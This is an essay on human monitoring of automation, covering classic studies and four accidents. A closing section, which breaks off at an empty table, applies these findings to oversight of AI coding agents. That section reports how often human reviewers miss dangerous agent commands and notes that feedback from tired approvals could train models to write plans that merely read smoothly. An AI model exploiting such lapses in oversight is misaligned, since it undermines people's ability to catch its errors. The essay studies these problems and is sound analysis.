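By 1980, automation was giving pilots more monitoring to do. That year, Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry published a paper on flight-deck automation that treated control and monitoring as separate tasks to automate. A computer can fly while the pilot monitors it for faults, or the pilot can fly while a computer monitors, as Fitts's group had preferred. Wiener and Curry argued that being able to automate a task was not reason enough to do it. Automation could remove some errors but introduce others, such as entering a wrong setting or obeying a false alarm.

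*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) drew on their work and applied the problem mainly to industrial plants. In her argument, a designer automates a process because operators are slow and make mistakes, but leaves them whatever tasks nobody knew how to automate. The designer also gives them the jobs of watching the automation and taking over when it fails, and somebody who only watches is badly prepared for both.

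Taking over from the machine requires skill with the controls. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. People lose this skill without practice, so an operator who has watched for years may control the process like a beginner. He also has trouble telling whether the original fault or his own corrections are causing the swings. He needs more skill than usual when he takes over, because something has probably gone wrong.

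The operator also needs to know what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator who must respond to a sudden failure has no such time. Operators gain a deeper knowledge of how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills.

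Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work to argue that even a motivated person can't monitor a machine effectively for much more than half an hour. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice if the alarms stop working. Making the operator keep a log helps little, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The plant uses a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than the operator can, so he can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable.

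Good automatic control can hide a fault. Suppose a ship under Minorsky's three-term control develops a steadily growing pull to one side. The accumulated-error term keeps adding rudder, so the heading looks almost normal until the rudder reaches its limit and the ship swings off course. A helmsman steering by hand would notice that he needed more and more rudder. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to watch for unusual movements in the variables they were correcting.

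Her final irony was that the most successful automation may require the most investment in training, because its operators get the least practice. She suggested letting them control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them a simulator. At one plant she knew of, operators switched to manual control at night without permission, unless a manager was present. She thought the response had to be automatic when a failure was too fast for anyone to handle, and that nobody should build the plant if this was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

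Bainbridge reported no experiment of her own. Later researchers tested several parts of her argument separately, and some held up better than others.

### Complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

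After about 20 minutes, people monitoring a system with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability varied. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gives the detection rates as 33% and 82%, respectively. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very well with either system, so fatigue from a long watch was not the cause. People with other work seem to have shifted their attention to it when the automation behaved predictably.

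Checking a reliable machine less often is often reasonable, even though it is called "complacency". If a failure has probability *p* and missing it does harm *L*, a check that would catch it is worth making only if *pL* is greater than the value of what the operator could otherwise do in that time. When a machine becomes a hundred times more reliable, the same check is worth a hundredth as much. A pilot who checks a reliable system as often as an unreliable one has less time for other tasks.

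Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how operators sample instruments, argued that a missed failure doesn't by itself show complacency, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a person should check and measure how often they do. In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey did something close to this by recording which readings people consulted before accepting an automatic diagnosis. Many skipped readings they needed. Those who had experienced wrong diagnoses during training checked more, but still didn't check everything.

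### One true alarm in 102

People may ignore alarms for an equally good reason. Suppose that an alarm catches 99% of faults, sounds falsely in 1% of normal cases, and watches a system with one fault in 10,000 cases. In a million cases:

| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases with a fault | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 normal cases | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The alarm sounds 10,098 times, and only 99 of those alarms, about one in 102, are real, even though the system can fairly be called "99% accurate". The false marks on mammograms arose in the same way.

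Catching the last 1% of faults would barely change the share of alarms that are real, but cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise it to about half. But designers often make alarms oversensitive because a missed fault looks worse than a false alarm. Operators may then ignore the alarms or switch them off.

An operator should still respond to such an alarm if a missed fault would do more than about a hundred times the harm of an unnecessary check. Silence is far more reliable, since a fault is present in only about one in 990,000 silent cases. An operator who learns from experience will therefore come to doubt the alarm and trust its silence. Both lessons are correct on average, but trusting the silence leaves him unprepared for the one fault in a hundred that the alarm misses.

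### Following the machine's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice, or its lack of a warning, over other available evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice without checking it or despite evidence against it.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick counted both kinds in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, gives the details. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong instructions for six more. The average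 numbers of correct responses were:

| Events | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid missed | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 for which the aid's instruction was wrong | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The numbers for wrong instructions follow from Skitka's other averages. Students without the aid received no instructions, so they only had to read the gauges and map correctly.)

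Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. They still did better overall, because they gained about 11 correct responses when the aid was right and lost about six when it failed. On these figures, they would have been better off without the aid only if a mistake made when it failed mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as one made when it worked. In an aircraft it could easily matter more than that, although a real warning system would also fail much less often.

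The students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. Those who agreed most strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But they answered that question after the experiment, so they may partly have been explaining what they had already done.

Professional pilots can make the same kind of mistake as students with a joystick and a few minutes of practice. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which the aircraft's warning system falsely announced an engine fire. Although the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire, nearly all of them shut down an engine. They then answered in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Mosier, Skitka and Heers also found that pilots were likely to "remember"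 confirming signs that had not been there. Pilots' own reports are therefore a poor way to find out whether they check the computer.

A simulator can exaggerate such errors because nobody is in danger and a false shutdown has no real consequences. It can also understate them, because participants who meet a dozen failures in an afternoon have much more reason to be suspicious than a pilot who hasn't seen one in years.

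### Out of the loop

A person who notices a failure may still be slow to deal with it. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied it in 1995 with a navigation task and an expert system that eventually failed. Some participants decided for themselves, some approved or could veto the system's choice, and some left the decisions to the system.

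After the failure, people who had relied on more automation took longer to decide what to do. They also had poorer situation awareness, the ability to perceive what is going on, understand it and predict what comes next. The information was on the screen throughout, and they had perceived it about as well as people working by hand, but they understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the likely cause was the change from actively making decisions to passively monitoring the automation.

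This supports Bainbridge's claim about current knowledge and suggests leaving part of the decision to the person as a remedy. Endsley and David Kaber tested this in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). People did best in normal operation when they generated the options and the computer carried them out, but those who had been carrying out actions themselves recovered better when the automation failed.

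More automation doesn't always make people worse at recovering from failures. Christopher Wickens, writing in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues (2013), *Human-Automation Interaction Research*, called the supposed trade-off between routine performance and recovery an oversimplification. He and his colleagues had found in 2010 that automation could improve routine performance without necessarily harming recovery. He suggested that clear displays and training in how the automation works could prevent that harm.

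### What made people check

Telling people to be careful had little effect. In a second experiment, Skitka gave the same aid to 48 students working alone and 48 pairs. Skitka told some that they *could* verify the aid's instructions and others that they *must*. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. For half the students, the word "Verify" also appeared beside every instruction.

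Students who received the training about errors followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but the training did not reduce errors of omission. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor a second crew member had a measurable effect. This counts against the idea that a second person automatically makes a system safer, though the second student also had a sheet of multiplication problems to do and could not press the buttons.

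In Mosier, Skitka and Heers's study, making pilots answerable for their decisions had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots describe themselves as accountable.

Changing the work itself has had better results. In 1996 Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy gave the automated monitoring task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and those people caught more of the automation's failures after it resumed. This is adaptive automation, in which the division of work changes during the task. It resembles Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of manual control in each shift, and it doesn't rely on people remembering to be vigilant.

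### Losing the skill

Ten minutes of practice may refresh someone's attention, but skill fades over a much longer time. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying were rusty but mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what to do next, and recognising instrument failures. Bainbridge had worried about both manual and thinking skills, but in this small group the thinking skills had declined more.

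The best-known evidence from medicine is Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues' 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the system in the three months before it arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the system arrived and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

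The fall of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the study was observational. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for three months, so other changes at the centres could have contributed. The workload changed, for example, with the centres doing 1,382 examinations in the later period, including those with AI. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of examinations. If the earlier 28.4% was typical, their results had fallen despite the system's help, which loss of skill alone doesn't explain well.

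Three months is also a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill. The doctors may instead have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and searched less actively when there was none. That would be closer to complacency, and practice without the system might reverse it quickly. A trial could distinguish these explanations by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, then testing all of them without it several times over the following months.

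Mitchell and colleagues later warned that people who learn a task with AI may never build the foundations they would need to supervise it. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested part of this in a randomised experiment published in January 2026. Fifty-two programmers, most of them junior, used an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The experiment measured learning in a single session, so it is more relevant to Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators than to whether experts forget what they know.

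## What happened when people and machines failed together?

Most of the monitoring experiments paired one person with one unreliable aid. In an accident, several people and several machines usually fail at once, and investigators may need years to work out what information each had. The records of four accidents are detailed enough to show what the machine sensed and displayed, what the people could have done, and how long they had to do it.

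### *Royal Majesty*, 1995

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna began to come apart, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using the ship's speed and heading. The estimate did not account for the wind and sea, which were pushing the ship west-southwest.

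The receiver signaled the change with a one-second series of chirps, like a wristwatch alarm. It also displayed "SOL" and "DR" in very small letters on a screen about three inches high in the chart room, behind the officers' console. It had a switch for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not connected one.

The receiver also marked its data as invalid in its messages to the autopilot. Raytheon, which made the receiver, assumed that the autopilot would check for these marks. STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a GPS receiver without a satellite signal to send blanks or stop sending, so its engineers had not programmed the autopilot to check. The autopilot steered by the estimated position as though it came from satellites.

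The autopilot did have a loud alarm for bad positions, which sounded if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own dead-reckoning estimate. But both positions now came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched while the ship drifted. After about 33 hours the ship was 17 miles off course, an average drift of roughly half a knot.

The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they took each position from the same GPS receiver. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have given the true position, but the officers treated it as a backup. The loud alarm had usually sounded in earlier GPS dropouts, so they had some reason to think GPS was working when it didn't sound.

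On the second evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected. Glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and set the radar to show only the nearest six miles. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, and he did nothing. He never saw the next buoy, but told the master that he had. Shortly after 10 p.m. a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket at 10:25.

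Nobody was hurt, and the accident cost about $7 million. A depth alarm might have warned the second officer up to 40 minutes earlier, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting used in port. The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's poor training, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the signs.

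STN Atlas changed its software to follow a newer version of the message standard and took steps to keep receivers with a dead-reckoning mode off its systems. The NTSB also asked for autopilots that compare independent receivers and for critical alarms that continue until somebody silences them. It wanted designers to work out, as aircraft engineers already did, what would happen if each part of a system failed.

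### USS *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's testimony with tapes from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system.

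Aegis tracked the airliner correctly throughout, recording a steady climb and the transponder code that the control tower had assigned. The mistake began when a separate indicator, which an operator used to read transponder codes, briefly showed a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had aimed the indicator at the area around the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner as the plane flew away, so the code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

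One crew member announced an F-14, and another attached that label to the aircraft on the large screens in front of the captain, Will Rogers. The screens could show typed labels but not real-time altitude, which somebody had to read from a smaller display on a console.

One officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. The ship had broadcast repeated warnings without getting an answer. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles, but held off because nobody had detected a fighter's radar. Then a petty officer began reporting that the aircraft was descending. The tapes and the crew's memories disagree badly:

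| Distance (nautical miles) | Altitude on the Aegis tapes | What a crew member remembered |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 feet | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 feet | 7,000 feet |

Fogarty's team could not fully explain this. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of an attack misperceive evidence against it. The crew may also have mixed up track numbers. Aegis first listed the airliner as number 4474 and then as 4131, and one operator briefly called up 4474 again when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, though it never exceeded about 385.

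The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the true altitude on his console. He passed on the report of a descent without looking at the console because he trusted the people who gave the report. The decision to fire came 20 to 30 seconds after the first such report.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the report mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it settled the question, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. Crist's view seems better. Rogers had already declined to fire once because he lacked evidence, and a dive towards the ship would have looked like evidence of an attack.

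The frigate USS *Sides* was about 18 miles away, and her captain judged the same aircraft harmless. He saw that it was climbing and not emitting a fighter's radar signals. He was also not in a gunfight, and the aircraft was not flying straight at him.

According to the US Department of Defense report, Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was "ascending" or "descending", and to separate crucial information from the rest. The Navy later set up TADMUS, a research programme on decisions under stress, which tested new displays and ways of training teams.

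### Aegis operating modes

Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes four Aegis modes that give the crew different amounts of control over firing. In manual, semi-automatic and "Auto SM" modes, the computer does progressively more of the preparation, but a person must still act before a missile launches. In "Auto-Special", the ship fires at anything that meets criteria the crew has set in advance, unless somebody stops it.

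In the released version of Fogarty's report, the section on the ship's settings is blank, but the timeline shows that people fired the missiles. An operator asked for confirmation of the order to engage, got it, and pressed a button marked "firing authorize". Rogers turned the firing key. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this was level 5 at most, where the machine acts only if a person approves.

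A crew member had typed the "F-14" label, but on a large screen it looked like an identification made by the computer. P. W. Singer's *Wired for War* (2009) is therefore partly right to present the shooting as a case of a crew that would not challenge its computer. Fogarty concluded that if Rogers had relied only on the computer's data, he might not have fired.

### Therac-25, 1985–87

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a cancer treatment machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no government ever officially investigated the machine. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which is based on public documents.

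The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, and a filter spread out the resulting rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam. If the strong beam came on while the turntable was set for electrons, it reached the patient at full strength.

In March 1986, an operator of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake. The operator moved the cursor back up, changed it to "e" for electrons and started the treatment. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets, and it could miss a correction made during that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam stayed at X-ray strength.

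The screen displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose much lower than the one prescribed. The reading was low because the beam had overwhelmed the radiation sensors. The operator pressed "P" for "proceed", and the machine fired again. She could not see or hear the patient because the camera was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had received perhaps a hundred times the intended dose and died five months later.

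Her response was normal on this machine. It often stopped for minor faults, as many as 40 times on some days, and the operator could usually restart it with one key. The manual did not explain the malfunction numbers. AECL later said that malfunction 54 meant a dose that was either too high or too low, but an operator needed to know which.

After a second overdose in Tyler three weeks later, the same operator and the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked out how to reproduce the fault by typing the correction quickly. The last known overdose, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The software skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a counter was zero. The counter could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass.

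The Therac-25 had some hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent a dangerous action, although people often say it had none. *Therac-25 software development and design* describes an interlock system that cut the power after a hardware fault. But the machine relied on software alone to stop the strong beam if the turntable was in the wrong place. An older model, the Therac-20, contained the same software error that was behind the Tyler deaths, but according to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, its hardware interlocks limited the harm.

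AECL's first remedy was to have hospitals disable the key that moved the cursor up. A later review could not establish that the code for selecting the beam's energy was reliable, and *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that AECL was therefore adding interlocks that did not depend on the computer. The company also replaced the malfunction numbers with meaningful messages and made operators re-enter the whole treatment after a fault involving the dose. The lesson that hardware backups should not depend on software may not have lasted, since Leveson warned thirty years later in *The Therac-25* that software often controls them too.

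### Überlingen, 2002

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft from their transponders. If a collision threatens, the two units coordinate, and one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. The German investigators' reconstruction, in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), runs as follows:

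| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller in Zurich tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew begins to report its TCAS descent |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

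The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. One pilot said the system was telling them to climb, and another answered that the controller was guiding them down. They kept descending, and the Boeing's crew also descended, following their TCAS instruction. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

The order of events matters in judging the Tupolev's crew. An early account, AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), placed the TCAS instruction before the controller's. In the final reconstruction, the controller spoke first, so the crew had already begun one manoeuvre when TCAS instructed them to make the opposite one. They also followed a person's instruction over a machine's, which is the reverse of automation bias.

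The controller, Peter Nielsen, did not know what TCAS had told the pilots to do, because the system did not send its instructions to the ground. He was working alone at two desks while a colleague rested, a practice tolerated by managers at his employer, Skyguide. Maintenance had shut down part of his conflict warning system and the main telephone lines. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to phone him but could not get through. If Nielsen had said nothing, the Tupolev would probably have climbed and the two aircraft would have missed each other.

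TCAS was designed for pilots to always follow its instructions, but the BFU found that the international rules and the manuals did not state this clearly. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, the BFU criticised Skyguide most widely, but also criticised the ambiguous rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO).

Controllers and TCAS had given crews conflicting instructions before the collision over Überlingen. Albright's *DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012) recounts how two Japanese airliners carrying 677 people nearly collided in January 2001 after a trainee controller contradicted TCAS. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002) described another such case and urged all crews to follow the system. EUROCONTROL was still preparing the bulletin when the Überlingen collision happened.

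In 2003 ICAO stated explicitly that pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. A later version of the software is better at reversing its instructions when one crew does not follow them. Some Airbus aircraft can now fly the manoeuvre automatically while the pilots monitor it.

### Checks that shared a source

The four accidents differ most in what the machine had sensed and in how long people had to act:

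| Accident | Sensed | Displayed | What people could have done | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Royal Majesty* | No satellites | A convincing map, and a tiny "DR" | Compared Loran-C, depth or a wider radar view | About 33 hours |
| *Vincennes* | A climbing airliner | "F-14" on the large screens, altitude on consoles | Read the altitude | 20 to 30 seconds from the first report of a descent |
| Therac-25 (Tyler) | A dose far too low | "Malfunction 54" | Nothing about the first dose, but not pressed "P" | Under a second for the first dose, then no limit |
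| Überlingen | Two aircraft converging | "Climb" | Climbed | 36 seconds |

Training and vigilance could have helped most on the *Royal Majesty*, where the failure was silent but the officers had more than a day to find it. Only a physical barrier would have stopped the first overdose in Tyler. On the *Vincennes*, the correct figure was available, but reading it took attention that the crew was giving to the gunboats. A trend arrow on the large screen would have taken almost no attention to read. The Tupolev's crew had to choose between two clear orders, and more information of the same kind would not have helped them decide which to obey.

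All but the last of these systems had checks that seemed independent but were not. If two checks each miss one error in 100 and fail independently, both will miss the same error once in 10,000 cases. If they rely on the same source, both could miss it as often as once in 100. The *Royal Majesty*'s alarm compared two estimates built from the same compass and speed log. Several people on the *Vincennes* believed the airliner was descending, but they were listening to one another on shared voice circuits. The Therac-25's software both controlled the beam and checked that it was safe to fire.

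The controller and TCAS were independent in the Überlingen collision, so they could contradict each other. An independent check therefore needs a rule, agreed beforehand, about which one to follow when they disagree.

Faulty code rarely caused these failures. Leveson and Turner observe that most computer-related accidents come from requirements that omit some condition, rather than from coding errors. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver and autopilot worked as their makers intended, as did Aegis and TCAS.

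### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly protect the technology by absorbing the blame for a failure. This happens when people blame an operator who had little control over what happened. Naughton, in *Moral crumple zones*, lists Elish's cases, which include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

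The idea partly fits what happened after the *Vincennes* shooting. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that they faulted the crew and cleared Aegis, a controversial and expensive system. But the Pentagon protected the crew as well as the system, and the crew faced few consequences. Crowe held Iran principally responsible and found no culpable conduct aboard the ship. Crist issued one letter of censure, to the officer who had passed on the altitude report, and the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn.

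On the *Royal Majesty*, the officers had little chance of knowing that their alarm was comparing an estimate with a near copy of itself. Blaming them for trusting it would be a good example of a moral crumple zone, but blaming the second officer for his conduct later that night would not. He had more than two hours, a radar he could have switched to a longer range, and lookouts telling him what they saw, and he gave the master false information. The company let him go, but the NTSB put much of the responsibility on the company and the equipment.

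The Therac-25's designers relied on the operator as a last safeguard but didn't give her the means to be one. The published account still mainly criticizes AECL, which at first insisted that its machine could not have caused the injuries. Patients were the first to suffer from misplaced confidence in the technology, even though their complaints contradicted it.

Nielsen suffered the worst consequences of any operator in the four cases. In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him. In 2007 a Swiss court instead held mainly management responsible, convicting three Skyguide managers and one other employee of negligent homicide.

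None of these inquiries blamed only the nearest operator. That is weak evidence against Elish, because all four cases were studied more thoroughly than usual. People may blame operators more readily in the first days after an accident, when officials and reporters know little about the equipment, or after smaller accidents that nobody examines closely.

### The case for holding operators responsible

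Operators sometimes do have control, and excusing them all would treat them as components. A ship's officer has authority over other people's lives because the owners and passengers expect him to use judgement, and that authority is hard to justify if he is not answerable for ignoring his lookouts. Blaming "the system" can also leave nobody accountable, since each designer, manager and regulator can point to somebody else's contribution.

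Another argument is that people take more care when they expect to answer for mistakes. The evidence for this is weaker, as Mosier, Skitka and Heers's experiment with pilots showed. Fear of punishment can also make people hide errors, and investigators depend on people to report them honestly.

Responsibility should therefore depend on what the person could have known and done. European aviation law has a similar principle, called "just culture", which protects staff from punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations. By that standard, the Tyler operator who pressed "P" did nothing blameworthy, because her experience with the machine had led her to see it as routine. The Tupolev's crew made a fatal choice when the rules were unclear about what to do. The second officer who reported a buoy he had not seen is much harder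 to excuse, whatever was wrong with the receiver.

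## Which lessons carry over to machine learning systems?

Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code is an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in many steps by running commands and changing files. In its original default setting, it asks the user's permission before each command or file change. That is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same level as Apollo's computer when it waited for an astronaut to press "proceed". Researchers disagree about how alike the two situations are. If they are alike, decades of research on pilots and plant operators should apply to people who use AI.

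### The case for transfer

Mitchell and colleagues start from Bainbridge's argument that automation weakens the skills its supervisors need. They add a danger that was absent from the industrial plants she wrote about. Developers often train models further on people's responses, so a tired user who approves any plan that reads smoothly may be training the next version to write smooth plans. This could not happen with an autopilot in 1983, because it could not learn which of its faults the pilot tended to overlook.

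Mitchell and colleagues want developers to have users record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, and to group related changes so that users can review them together. They want employers to schedule breaks, rotate staff and have them regularly work without AI. Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the overseer catches them, though the researchers concede that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

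These recommendations rest on a review of other people's studies, and nobody has tested them all together. Regular work without AI has the best support from the older experiments, since ten minutes of manual monitoring helped people catch later failures. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest prompts that make users question their assumptions, but these look less promising because the word "Verify" beside every instruction had no measurable effect on Skitka's students.

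*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models oversight as a control loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides whether to intervene, and then watches the effect of any intervention. Several such loops can run at different speeds. For example, a radiologist corrects one report today, while a developer retrains a program whose accuracy has slipped over months. For each loop, a designer should ask whether the overseer can get, notice and interpret the right information, and has the authority, skill and time to act. The Therac-25's operator in Tyler could not get the information she needed.

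The framework came out of a 2025 research seminar. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down everyone's duties showed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The exercise can therefore find a gap in how duties are assigned, but whether it prevents harm is unknown. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact.

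### What users approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To judge that, one has to know how often a careful person would refuse. Moray made a similar argument about operators and their instruments.

Counting the dangerous commands that people stop is more useful. In test results reported by the website Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a program that sorts commands into safe and dangerous, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

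Anthropic has now made automatic review the default on several of its subscription plans. It has a commercial interest in this, since users get more work out of an agent that doesn't stop to ask. Still, Mackworth also found that people miss more as a watch goes on, and the decline here is much steeper. The classifier let through 116 dangerous commands, and users who know it is checking have less reason to look for them.

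Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the agent's *plans*. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but the figure shows that people don't approve everything. Plans come up for approval less often than commands and are easier to judge as a whole. The Utah ventilator rules had a similar advantage.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent acts. However, users show some signs of adapting. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give it more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. They have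 moved from what Billings called management by consent to management by exception. This may be a better use of their attention, but only if they notice when something is unusual.

### Is there a loop at all?

Wilson and colleagues think the comparison fails because the AI systems that organisations use to make decisions have no feedback loop like the one in Sheridan's diagram of a remote machine. In that diagram, measurements flow from the sensors to a person, and instructions flow back to motors that change what the sensors measure next. A program that scores loan applications, by contrast, takes data from many places and sends its decision to the applicant, so an employee who reviews the score is a step in a one-way process.

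Companies can misuse the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure people, without explaining what the human does or whether it helps. This has been called "humanwashing", after "greenwashing". Some rights under European data protection law also cover only decisions based "solely on automated processing", so adding a reviewer who changes nothing could deprive an applicant of those rights.

This argument is good for loans but much weaker for agents. A bank eventually learns which borrowers default, but it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it lacks at least half of the feedback. A coding agent runs a test, reads the error message and changes the code, which is a closed loop in the ordinary engineering sense. A user who interrupts the agent is part of that loop, just as Brooks was when he pressed STOP on his undersea arm.

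Wilson and colleagues accept that a loop exists when people's corrections train a program, but they point out that nobody designed such loops for oversight. They advise asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it, which is useful whether or not one likes the loop metaphor.

### Five conditions

Much of the older engineering relied on a known task, a measurable error, a stable machine, a trained operator and enough time to act. A coding agent meets few of these conditions reliably:

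| Condition | Ship under automatic steering | Coding agent | Does the agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
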